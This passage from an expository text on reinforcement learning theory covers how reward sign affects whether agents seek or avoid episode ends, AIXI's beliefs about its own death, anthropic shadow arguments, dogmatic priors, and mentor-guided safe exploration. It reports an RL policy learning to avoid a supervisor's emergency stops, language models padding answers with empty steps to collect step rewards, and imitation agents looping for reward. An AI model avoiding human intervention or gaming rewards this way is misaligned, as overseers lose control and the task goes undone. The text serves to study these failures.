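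Unlike death, the end of an episode lets the learner start another and learn from how the last one ended. Within an episode, though, the reward range influences whether the agent avoids or seeks the end in the same way as it does for death. Some designers use this effect deliberately. In the version of the Ant benchmark that *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses, a simulated walking robot earns a constant bonus of 1.0 for each step it is in a healthy state, which encourages it to stay upright.

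The effect caused trouble in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations without access to the expert's reward. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability p that a step came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with p. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examined two common reward formulas: −log(1 − p), which is always positive, and log p, which is always negative.

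Kostrikov and colleagues showed the problem with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A second route returns from state 2 to state 1 once before continuing to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives p = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, p = 2/3 for the step to the goal, and about zero for the backward step, which the expert never takes. With the positive formula and base-10 logarithms, these steps earn about 0.30, 0.48 and 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent earns 0.77 by copying the expert and 1.06 by taking the route with the loop. They note that Andrew Ng and co-authors had described such loops in 1999.

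In another test, Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent without expert data on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used an untrained discriminator that gave p = 1/2 for every step, so the reward was always the same positive constant. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score. With a constant reward c, a policy's value is c × S, and the agent can increase it only by staying up longer. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned anything from the demonstrations.

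Negative rewards caused the opposite failure. A third formula can give positive or negative rewards, but early in training it gave mostly negative ones because the discriminator could easily tell an untrained agent from an expert. Agents often learned to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues solved this by letting the discriminator learn a reward for the state after the end of an episode, based on whether the expert's episodes also end there. In effect, the algorithm infers an explicit death reward from the demonstrations.

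Later researchers still adjust either the sign of the rewards or the value of the final state. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, explain that a robot with positive learned rewards may never finish its task, because finishing stops the rewards. They describe subtracting the maximum reward from every reward, which makes all rewards negative and finishing attractive. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) instead treats the value of the final state as a setting that should be lowered when rewards are positive and raised when they are negative.

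*Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) describes an agent that loses 1 each time it calls a resource-intensive simulator, up to a limit of L calls. Without a further penalty, the agent could earn the maximum total of zero by never calling the simulator and never solving the problem. The designers therefore added an explicit penalty that brings the total for every unsuccessful episode to −L − 1. The worst successful episode earns −L, so success always earns more than failure.

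Rewards learned from human preferences may not have a meaningful zero. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that adding a constant to the learned function does not change how well it fits the preference data. But if episodes vary in length, the constant can determine whether ending an episode is desirable. One remedy is to continue each episode forever in a final state with reward 0 and include these steps in the learning, which fixes the zero of the reward scale.

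A human's decision to stop an agent can have the same effect as a crash. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert supervises a policy during training and can trigger an emergency stop. When the stop counted as the end of the episode, the policy learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. Interventions carried no penalty, but losing all later reward was enough to make the policy avoid them. The remedy was to stop the episode but keep the value of the next situation in the estimate, so that an intervention no longer counted as losing all later reward.

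Language models show the effect when they receive a reward for each step of their reasoning. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model on mathematics problems. Rewarding only correct answers raised its accuracy from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added mostly positive rewards for individual steps, the model padded its answers with meaningless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji, and accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data. Subtracting a threshold from each step's reward and capping the result at zero removed the gain from padding, and accuracy recovered to 30.3%. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, saw the reverse when one version of their method penalised answers with more steps, and the model learned to write everything as one very long step.

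The sign rule concerns rewards that accumulate over time, and it can fail when the only reward comes at the end. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a model on four problems that it never solved, so every answer earned −0.5, whatever its length. Under the sign rule, negative rewards should favour short episodes, but the answers grew longer. Without discounting, long and short wrong answers have the same value, so the reward favoured neither. Fatemi and colleagues attribute the growth to the training algorithm, which averages its loss over all the words of an answer and so dilutes the penalty for long answers.

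## Why surviving convinces a Bayesian agent that it is safe

Unlike AIμ, which is given a true model of its environment, AIξ and AIXI have to estimate how dangerous theirs is, and while they are alive their evidence comes only from cycles they have survived. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated probability of death tends to zero in safe environments and, under certain conditions, in risky ones too. They call the second result counterintuitive, because the agent becomes more confident that it is safe when it has been in danger. But this follows from ordinary Bayesian updating, and it is hard to say what the agent should believe instead.

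### Learning that a safe environment is safe

By Theorem 9, if the true environment μ is computable and safe, then the loss of AIXI's mixture ξ tends to zero with μ-probability 1, whatever actions AIXI takes.

The proof rests on the fact that μ is one of the environments in the mixture. Every string of percepts therefore has at least w_μ times as much probability under ξ as under μ:

ξ(e_1…e_n | a_1…a_n) ≥ w_μ × μ(e_1…e_n | a_1…a_n)

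The logarithm of the ratio of μ's probability for the string to ξ's never exceeds ln(1/w_μ), however long the string is. This logarithm is a sum with one term for each cycle. The expected value of each term is the relative entropy of the two predictions, which is never negative and is zero only if ξ predicts exactly as μ does. The expected total over infinitely many cycles is finite, so with probability 1 the relative entropies shrink to zero and ξ's probability for each percept approaches μ's. Because there are finitely many percepts, the sum of ξ's probabilities over all percepts approaches the sum of μ's, which is always one. The loss of ξ therefore tends to zero.

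Martin and colleagues state only the limit, but the same argument also bounds how much the agent can overestimate its risk of death over its whole life. If μ's next-percept probabilities sum to one and ξ's sum to 1 − L, where L is the estimated probability of death, the relative entropy in that cycle is at least −ln(1 − L), which is at least L. The expected sum of these estimates over all cycles is therefore at most ln(1/w_μ), which for AIXI is ln 2 · K(μ). If the shortest description of the environment is 100 bits long, the expected sum is at most about 69, and the expected number of cycles in which the estimate exceeds 10% is at most 693.

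### Surviving a real danger

Every risky environment μ has a safe counterpart, μ_norm, which sends the same percepts in the same proportions but never fails to send one. Theorem 10 shows that if the agent's class contains both, the ratio of μ's posterior weight to μ_norm's never rises on any history.

To find this ratio, write out the two posterior weights. Both have the mixture's probability of the history as a divisor, so it cancels. What remains is the ratio of the prior weights times the ratio of the probabilities that μ and μ_norm gave to the history. Because of the rescaling, μ gave whichever percept arrived exactly 1 − L times the probability that μ_norm did, where L is μ's loss in that cycle. After t cycles, the ratio is

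w_μ(h) / w_norm(h) = (w_μ / w_norm) × (1 − L_1) × (1 − L_2) × … × (1 − L_t)

No factor exceeds one, so the ratio never rises. It stays the same after a cycle with no risk of death and falls after every risk the agent survives. The content of the percept makes no difference, because the two environments differ only in how likely a percept is to arrive. Martin and colleagues point out that the only event that could favour μ over μ_norm is the agent's own death, from which it cannot learn.

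### A risk of ten per cent per step

Suppose an environment has one possible percept and fails to send it with probability 10% in each step. Its normalised version sends the percept every time. An agent gives each environment a prior weight of 1/2. It estimates the risk in the next step as the posterior weight of the risky environment times 10%.

| Steps survived | Share of agents in the risky world still alive | Posterior weight of the risky world | Estimated risk in the next step |
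|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 90% | 47% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 59% | 37% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 12% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If the world is risky, the last column should be 10% in every row. After 50 steps, the agent's estimate is too low by a factor of almost 200. But only about 0.5% of agents in the risky world survive long enough to make an error this large.

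Such a belief can change what an agent does. In the original perilous environment, action 2 is fatal with probability 1/2. Always taking it has a value of 2/3, while always taking the safe action has a value of 1. In the normalised version, always taking action 2 has a value of 2. An agent that gives the perilous environment weight w and the normalised one weight 1 − w values action 2 at 2 − 4w/3, which is more than the safe action's value of 1 whenever w is below 3/4.

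With w = 0.7, the agent takes action 2 in the first cycle. If it survives, w falls to 0.54 and the value of continuing rises from 1.07 to 1.28. It will take the same risk in every cycle until it dies, which happens in the second cycle on average. With w = 0.8, it never takes action 2, so it learns nothing about that danger.

### The limit in a risky environment

Theorem 11 extends the result from a ratio between two environments to the whole mixture. If μ is computable and risky, and μ_norm is in the class, then AIXI's estimated death probability tends to zero with μ-probability 1, for any sequence of actions. The proof gives a bound:

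Σ_t E_μ[(μ_norm(e_t | h, a) − ξ(e_t | h, a))²] ≤ ln 2 · K(μ_norm)

The first step of the proof replaces E_μ, the average over the histories that μ produces, with the average over those that μ_norm produces. This cannot lower the total, because μ_norm assigns every history at least as much probability as μ does. The second step uses the argument behind Theorem 9, with μ_norm as the true environment. Because μ_norm is a computable measure with prior weight 2^(−K(μ_norm)), the relative entropies sum to at most ln 2 · K(μ_norm), and the squared differences are no larger. Since the total is finite, the terms must converge to zero, so the mixture converges to μ_norm, which has no loss.

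The theorem depends above all on μ_norm being in the class. Martin and colleagues call this assumption "not very restrictive" for AIXI. That is fair for computable environments, because if μ's probabilities are computable, so are the rescaled ones. The claim is less clearly true for environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. Rescaling can take such an environment out of AIXI's class, as it does with the universal mixture. Theorem 11 excludes these cases by requiring μ to be computable.

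Martin and colleagues also restrict the theorem to AIXI's prior, but the argument seems to hold for any AIξ agent that gives μ_norm a positive weight w. The bound is then the same, with ln(1/w) on the right-hand side.

If the class does not contain μ_norm, the agent's estimate of its risk of death need not fall to zero. Suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses, a risk of 10% per step and a risk of 5%, with equal prior weight. After surviving 50 steps, it gives the 10% hypothesis a weight of about 6% and estimates the risk at 5.3%. However long it survives, its estimate will never fall below 5%. Survival shifts the agent's belief towards the safest hypothesis in its class, and AIXI's class always contains one with no risk.

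A prior can also allow risks arbitrarily close to zero but give no weight to zero itself. If every constant risk between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, the estimate after n survived steps is 1/(n + 2), by a rule due to Laplace. This is 8.3% after ten steps and 1.9% after 50. The estimate still tends to zero, but much more slowly than in the table, where perfect safety gets half of the prior weight.

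AIXI would probably give perfect safety more than half of its prior weight, because a program that sends the same percept forever is likely to be shorter than one that must also specify a 10% chance of stopping. If it is ten bits shorter, the safe world starts with 1,024 times the weight of the risky one, and the agent's first estimate of the risk is about 0.01%.

### What "with μ-probability 1" leaves out

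Theorem 11 describes what happens as t goes to infinity. An agent that faces a 10% risk of death in every step survives n steps with probability 0.9^n, which tends to zero, so all endless histories together have probability zero. A statement about endless histories holds with μ-probability 1 if the exceptions have probability zero, so here every such statement does. One could equally prove that the agent's estimate tends to 10%, or to 100%. Martin and colleagues do not discuss this case.

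The bound on the squared differences is no more informative for this environment. The agent survives to make its t-th prediction with probability at most 0.9^(t−1), and these upper bounds sum to 10 over all t. Since the squared difference between two probabilities is at most one, the expected total for each percept is at most 10 for any method of prediction, including one that ignores all evidence.

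If the risks shrink quickly enough, the agent has a positive chance of living forever, so the limit is meaningful. Suppose that the risk in cycle t is 1/(t + 1)², which gives 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The agent then lives forever with probability 1/2. With equal prior weights, the posterior weight of the risky environment falls from 1/2 towards 1/3, but never below. The agent's estimate of the risk still tends to zero, which is correct because the true risk does too.

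In any environment, the true risk of death, like the agent's estimate of it, tends to zero along an endless history with μ-probability 1. The chance of surviving every risk on such a history is the product of all the factors 1 − L_t, which is positive only if the risks have a finite sum (leaving aside a cycle of certain death) and therefore tend to zero. Histories on which the product is zero contribute nothing to the probability of living forever. Martin and colleagues write that the agent's estimate vanishes whatever the true death probability, but no environment gives an agent a positive chance of living forever under a risk that does not tend to zero.

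The agent can be badly wrong only within a finite life, and Theorem 10 gives its exact degree of confidence at every step of that life. The intermediate line in the proof of Theorem 11 also helps, because it averages over μ_norm instead of μ. If the risk is the same after every history, agents that survive n steps in μ receive percepts with the same frequencies as agents in μ_norm. The limit on unfounded fear then applies to the survivors, however few they are. In the 10% example, their estimated death probabilities can never add up to more than ln 2, or about 0.69, while the true risks over 50 steps add up to 5.

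### Whether the agent is mistaken

Suppose 2,000 agents are split evenly between the risky world and its safe counterpart, so that the prior matches the actual proportions. After ten steps, about 349 agents are alive in the risky world and all 1,000 in the safe one. About 35 of these 1,349 survivors, or 2.6%, will die in the next step, which is the same risk that each survivor estimates for itself.

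An agent whose estimates match frequencies in this way is well calibrated. A Bayesian agent is well calibrated if its prior weights are the true frequencies of the environments. By the definition of the mixture, its estimated risk of death is the average of the risks in all candidate environments, weighted by how probable each one is given the history. With those prior weights, this average is also the share of agents with this history that will die.

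The error appears only if we look at the risky world by itself. There, 349 agents estimate their risk at 2.6%, and a tenth of them die in the next step. The 1,000 agents in the safe world overestimate their risk, which is zero. Over whole lives, these errors balance exactly. An agent in the safe world never dies, but its risk estimates add up to about 0.68, just under the limit of ln 2. An agent in the risky world dies once, and its estimates add up to 0.32 on average. The two totals sum to one, which matches the one death between the two agents.

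An agent that didn't learn from survival would make much worse predictions. After 50 steps, it would still put its chance of dying in the next step at 5%, its first estimate. About 1,005 of the 2,000 agents are alive by then, so a 5% chance would mean about 50 deaths in the next step, but the expected number is about one half.

This kind of calibration is guaranteed only when environments are drawn from the agent's prior, so it gives a designer limited reassurance. If a designer puts all 2,000 agents in the risky world, they underestimate the danger from the first step, at 5% instead of 10%, before survival has changed their estimates. Nobody draws AIXI's environment at random from the universal prior, so AIXI has no guarantee that its estimates match real frequencies. A critic should question the agent's initial weight on safety, because the later estimates follow from it by arithmetic.

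The error does not seem to come from the agent's inability to observe its own death. Suppose we replace the original environments in the mixture with the equivalent death-state environments. An agent that dies then receives the death-percept e^d and rules out μ_norm at once. But the ordinary percepts have the same probabilities as before, so an agent that has not yet received e^d has exactly the posterior weights in the table, and its estimate after ten steps is still 2.6%.

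### Observation selection effects

Martin and colleagues attribute AIXI's growing confidence to an "observation selection effect". AIXI experiences only histories on which it stays alive, and it infers from them that the environment is safe. They take the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Anthropic Bias* (2002) introduces the idea with a fishing net. If the net cannot hold fish shorter than six inches, catching a hundred longer fish is no evidence that the pond lacks smaller ones. An observation selection effect is a bias of this kind that arises because every observation requires an observer.

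Bostrom's example is the evolution of intelligent life on Earth. This does not show that intelligent life evolves easily, because observers will find themselves on a planet where it evolved, however rare such planets are. Bostrom adds that this reasoning holds only if intelligent life would have evolved somewhere under both the hypothesis that it evolves easily and the hypothesis that it does not. If one hypothesis makes it unlikely that there would be any observers, their existence counts against it.

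This condition does not hold for AIXI, which is one agent in one environment. In the risky world, there is a 99.5% chance that nobody will be there to observe step 50, while in the safe world an observer is certain to be there. Survival is therefore evidence for safety by Bostrom's criterion. The term "observation selection effect" fits AIXI's situation only loosely, because it usually refers to a reason to distrust an inference, and here the inference is sound.

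A later paper, *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), leads to the opposite advice. It argues that the historical record makes us underestimate the probability of catastrophes that could have prevented our existence. In its simplest model, a supervolcanic eruption occurs with probability 1/2 in a given period, and humanity survives an eruption with probability 1/10. Among the worlds with survivors, the share that had an eruption is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. The paper concludes that the actual probability is 5.5 times the survivors' estimate. This factor is larger for deadlier events and infinite for events that nobody could survive. The paper infers that historical estimates of such events deserve "no confidence".

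Death, when defined as missing probability, is an event of this type because no agent has a percept after it. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, an agent in the 10% example should learn nothing from surviving 50 steps.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, traces the factor of 5.5 to neglecting survival as evidence. If we already know that the probability of an eruption is 1/2, we should expect survivors to find a lower frequency of 1/11 in their past. But survivors have to infer the probability, and their long survival is strong evidence that eruptions are rare. The past frequency of 1/11 then raises their estimate above what survival alone would suggest. The two effects cancel, and the best estimate is close to 1/11, the frequency that the survivors observed.

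One of Thomas's examples replaces death with a dog's bark, which leaves the mathematics unchanged. Jacob flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. Each time it does, his dog Gemma barks with a known probability, but she never barks during the series. Her silence suggests that there were few heads, but once Jacob has counted them, it is no further evidence about the coin, because the probability that she stays silent depends only on the number of heads.

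Another example compares two observers, Jack and Jill. Jack lives on Earth and would not exist if an eruption had ended life there. Jill lives on Mars and studies Earth from a safe distance. She can clearly use Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack has the same evidence, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas argues that this difference has no bearing on the rate of eruptions. In the 10% example, an observer who, like Jill, is outside the environment, shares the agent's prior and watches it survive ten steps will also give the risky world a weight of 26%.

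The formula in Theorem 10 also applies to estimates of real risks. Thomas discusses a 2019 calculation by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall of the natural extinction risk for *Homo sapiens*, a species about 200,000 years old. Surviving that long is about a million times as likely if the annual risk is 1 in 100 million as it is if the annual risk is 7 in 100,000. The three researchers worried that observers would necessarily find that they had a long past, so they adjusted for this. Thomas replies that a long past is evidence of low risk even if only those with a long past can examine that evidence.

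In the blog post *Anthropically Blind*, King reaches the same conclusion by asking which forecasts an agent would choose in advance. A coin is either fair or always lands on zero, with equal prior probability, and the forecaster dies if it lands on one. Before each flip, the forecaster states the probability of a one and receives a score that rewards accuracy. The score goes to a friend, so it counts even if the forecaster dies. After seven zeros, a forecaster who refused to learn from survival would still say 1/4. The forecast with the highest expected score, as calculated before the first flip, is 1/258. The product formula gives the same answer, since the weight of the fair coin falls to 1/129 and the chance of a one is half of that.

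King supports this with a construction much like the death-state. Instead of dying, the agent continues to exist but can only "do nothing", with every utility unchanged. No observations are then missing, so there is nothing to adjust for, and the best policy is the same as before.

The strongest remaining case for an anthropic shadow involves many worlds at once. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow too*, another blog post, considers a cold war whose probability of causing extinction is either 99% or 10%, with both values equally likely beforehand. It applies two rival rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random observer in our universe. The self-indication assumption also gives more weight to universes with more observers. Under both rules, people living after the cold war should favour the 10% risk over the 99% risk by 90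 to 1.

A commenter on the post describes an exception. Suppose the universe has many such planets, so some survive under either hypothesis, and we treat ourselves as randomly drawn from only those observers who live after the invention of nuclear weapons. Under the self-sampling assumption, we then learn nothing from our survival. Bostrom's condition holds in this case because observers like us would exist whichever hypothesis is true. The result depends on a narrow choice of whom to count, which the post's author regards as odd.

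AIXI makes no such choice, because its mixture assigns probabilities to the percepts of a single agent and it never has to work out which of several observers it is. It also has a prior before its first percept, and so before it has survived anything. Humans came into existence only after the billions of years of survival that led to them, and King concedes that the argument from advance commitment is weaker for events before one's own birth. These differences leave room for disagreement about humanity's past that is absent in AIXI's case.

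That debate continues. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still holds that survival bias may lead humanity to underestimate natural catastrophes, and estimates that correcting for it would, in most plausible cases, reduce estimates of how long the Earth will remain habitable by one or two orders of magnitude. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that this type of reasoning applies to any set of things subject to uncertain selection, not only to observers.

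A genuine selection effect can arise for people who study such agents. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is weak evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found centenarians anyway. A designer who starts 1,000 agents in the risky world and questions only those still running after 50 steps makes the same mistake. About five are left, and each estimates its risk at 0.05%. The designer can get a far better estimate by counting the roughly 995 agents that have stopped.

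## What the agent believes about dangers it has not tried

An agent that starts out believing strongly enough that an action is dangerous never tries it, so the belief never changes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with a cliff. Action a certainly keeps the agent alive and produces a percept e, while action a′ is jumping off, after which the agent receives no percept.

Suppose the agent divides its belief between this environment μ and a normalised version μ_norm, in which a jump is harmless and also brings e. (Normalisation is undefined if a jump is certain to kill, but giving the jump a 1% chance of survival fixes this without changing the argument.) If e carries a positive reward, the agent will not jump, however little weight it gives to μ, because it would gain nothing by jumping in μ_norm and would probably lose all later reward in μ.

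The ratio of μ's weight to μ_norm's falls only when the agent survives a risk. Action a carries no risk, so taking it leaves the ratio unchanged. An agent that starts out 30% sure that jumping kills is still 30% sure after a million cycles of taking only action a.

### Living for ever without being immortal

The theorems about AIXI's vanishing death probability hold for any sequence of actions, but they limit only the agent's on-sequence errors, which are errors in predicting what follows the actions it actually takes. They don't limit its off-sequence errors, such as those about the jump if it never jumps, because the agent never receives the percepts that would correct them.

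Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI learns that it will survive the actions it takes, and so will live for ever. It does not necessarily learn that it is immortal, meaning that it would survive every action open to it. It can become sure of that only by taking risks and surviving them.

A small difference in the prior can therefore lead to very different beliefs. In the perilous environment, the agent that starts with a weight of 0.7 on the danger takes action 2 in every cycle. If it is alive after ten cycles, its estimate of the risk has fallen from 35% to 0.1%, even though it had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving that long if the danger is real. The agent that starts with a weight of 0.8 never takes action 2, so its estimate stays at 40%, and it gives up half of the available reward forever if there is no danger.

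By the same arithmetic, a death-seeking agent loses confidence in a way of dying each time it fails. Suppose each cycle brings a reward of −1 and one action, the exit, might end the interaction. Under one hypothesis the exit works with probability 1/2 at each attempt, and under the other it never works. Starting from equal weights, the agent gives the first hypothesis a weight of 1/3 after one failed attempt, 1/5 after two and 1/9 after three. Its estimated chance that the next attempt will work falls from 1/4 to 1/6, 1/10 and 1/18.

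If a failed attempt brings at least as much reward as waiting, the agent keeps trying, because even a slight chance of success is worth taking. This changes if a failed attempt brings −1.5 instead of −1. With the running example's discount weights, trying once and then waiting has a value of −0.94, compared with −1 for waiting from the start, so the agent tries once. After one failure, another attempt has a value of −1.04, so the agent gives up for good, even if the next attempt would have a 50% chance of working.

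### Where a belief in danger can come from

The agent cannot learn from its own death, but other evidence can affect its beliefs about the cliff if environments that differ in what happens after the jump also differ in how probable they make something the agent has already perceived. A prior that favours short descriptions creates many such connections between the jump and past perceptions, because a general law is usually shorter than a law with exceptions.

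Suppose the agent considers three laws. Under the first, long falls harm nobody. Under the second, they destroy everyone who falls. The third is the same as the second except that it spares the agent, which makes its description ten bits longer. At first, the agent gives just under a 50% probability that a long fall would kill it. It then watches another agent fall and be destroyed, which rules out the first law. The second law has 1,024 times the weight of the third, so the agent is now 99.9% sure that a fall would kill it. This assumes that the agent's hypotheses can connect what happens to another body with the end of its own percepts.

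Analogies with other hazards work in the same way. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes such a link instead of deriving it from a prior. It treats each situation as a point in a space of features and supposes that a mentor whom the agent can consult has shown a suitable action for one point. The paper assumes that using that action at a nearby point lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between the points. This assumption, called local generalisation, lets the agent judge a situation it has never met, but its judgement is only as good as the measure of similarity.

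Non-fatal injuries can raise the agent's estimate of its risk of death by ruling out environments without injuries. They cannot favour a risky environment over its normalised version, which produces the same injuries in the same proportions. Suppose a hazardous world injures the agent with probability 10% per cycle and kills it with probability 1%. The agent gives this world a weight of 1/4, its normalised version 1/4, and a harmless world 1/2, so it estimates its risk of death at 0.25% per cycle. One injury eliminates the harmless world and raises the estimate to about 0.5%, even though surviving the cycle slightly lowers the weight of the hazardous world relative to its normalised version.

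In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) compare this kind of learning to childhood. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that the child can recover from mistakes, and may break an arm but not a neck. By adulthood, the child should know enough to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

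### Fears that the agent never tests

A prior can also make an agent believe that something harmless is dangerous. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that such a belief can determine almost everything AIXI does. For any computable policy π, however foolish, they construct an environment ν that sends the same percepts as an ordinary universal mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, it receives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. Since all rewards lie between 0 and 1, hell is the worst possible outcome and has the same value as death.

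They then combine the two into a new mixture:

ξ′ = (1/2) × ν + (ε/2) × ξ

Here ε is a small positive number. The new mixture gives every environment in the class some weight, so it is still universal. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, and their posterior weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). A departure from π yields no reward in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Whenever following π is worth more than ε under ξ, the agent's only optimal action is the one π prescribes.

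Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.1, AIXI is 91% sure that disobeying the policy π leads to hell, and it obeys whenever it expects a reward above 0.1 from doing so. It disobeys only when obeying would bring so little reward that it has little to lose. If its task is to predict a sequence of bits and π gets only every third bit right, AIXI keeps following π and receives an average reward of 1/3 per cycle, although random guessing would average 1/2.

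Requiring a natural measure of description length would not exclude all such priors. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the universal machine behind the prior and a standard reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program. For ε = 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs only four extra bits to simulate the ordinary one. How many extra bits the ordinary machine needs to simulate the dogmatic one depends largely on the complexity of π, so few are needed when π is simple. The requirement also leaves open which reference machine to choose. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike extended the theorem to classes that do not contain the mixture ξ, by pairing each environment with a partner that behaves identically under π and punishes any departure from it.

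With both the cliff and the dogma, the agent avoids an action, its experience fits the feared environment and the harmless one equally well, and the prior alone determines what it believes. An outside observer can say that one fear is justified and the other is not, but the agent has no evidence to distinguish them.

### Why thorough exploration ends in destruction

The usual remedy for a bad prior is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its posterior weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. It will sometimes draw an environment in which leaving π is harmless, and so test its belief that leaving π is dangerous.

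Such methods aim at asymptotic optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its value approaches the best value available from its current position, with probability 1. The weak version requires this only on average over time. An agent in a trap meets both standards, because no other policy would do better from there. Catt (2022) notes in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal, and describes an agent called Inq that achieves strong asymptotic optimality by exploring at random times.

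Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that this standard is dangerous. Their theorem covers any event E, including the agent's destruction. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 either E happens or E becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can no longer reach its own destruction as incapacitated, since an agent with normal powers in the real world could find a way to destroy itself. (They accept that this would be an odd description of a chess program.)

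The definition of destruction is deliberately left open. Because the environments used have probabilities that sum to one, destruction could mean receiving zero reward forever, as in the death-state that is equivalent to missing probability.

The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, the No Heaven Assumption. Under this assumption, with rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's value eventually stays below some fixed number less than 1. The theorem needs this because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward could safely stop exploring.

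The first step of the proof is to show that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it tries some course of action, such as jumping, only n times. Consider a second environment, identical to the true one until jump n + 1, that gives the maximum reward forever after that jump. This environment is computable, and the agent's history is equally consistent with both. In the second environment, one more jump would be worth 1, but the agent never makes it and its value stays below 1, so it is not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the definition.

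If a course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 0.7%, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, in which the dangerous situation must recur with a positive long-run frequency.

The heavens in this proof are the opposite of Leike and Hutter's hell. Both are contrived environments that match everything the agent has seen and differ only after an action it has not taken. An asymptotically optimal agent cannot ignore any such heaven, however improbable. The theorem no longer applies if the designer drops the requirement that the agent succeed in every computable environment. It also does not show how soon the agent will be destroyed.

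AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which action 0 always earns 1/2, and action 1 earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The prior probability that this time never comes is 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start has a value of 0.5875, which is better than the 1/2 from always taking action 0. If action 1 still earns nothing at time 100, the probability that it never will earn anything is at least 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, which is less than 1/2, so the agent stops trying action 1.

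An agent that stops exploring may miss a large reward. Cohen and colleagues still consider stopping reasonable, given what thorough exploration leads to. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

### Leaving the risks to a mentor

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that no algorithm can avoid every trap in an arbitrary environment. If one of two untried actions leads to lasting high reward and the other to lasting low reward, an agent without further information can only guess which to take. A mentor who knows which is which can supply that information before the agent tries either.

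Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor. The more information it expects to gain from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to defer. Because its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, its probability of deferring falls to zero, and its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

In an experiment, Mentee moved around a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee outearned both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The guarantee covers only exploration, so a wrong generalisation can still destroy Mentee when it acts on its own beliefs.

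The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) ranks its candidate environments by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a fraction β of its belief, say 95%. It then picks the policy whose worst value across these environments is highest. If every policy has a worst value of zero, it defers to a mentor. It may also defer if the mentor would do much better according to a mentor policy and an environment drawn at random from its beliefs.

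The safety theorem deliberately relies on a fear that the agent never tests, which is that any unprecedented event may be fatal. For an event E that has never happened, let μ_E be an environment identical to the true environment μ until E occurs, after which the reward is 0 for ever. Until E happens, no percept can favour μ over μ_E, just as no percept counts against the fatal cliff. If β is high enough, μ_E stays among the environments that the agent considers. The worst-case value of causing E is then zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

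The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own choice is at most

(1 − β) / w(μ_E)

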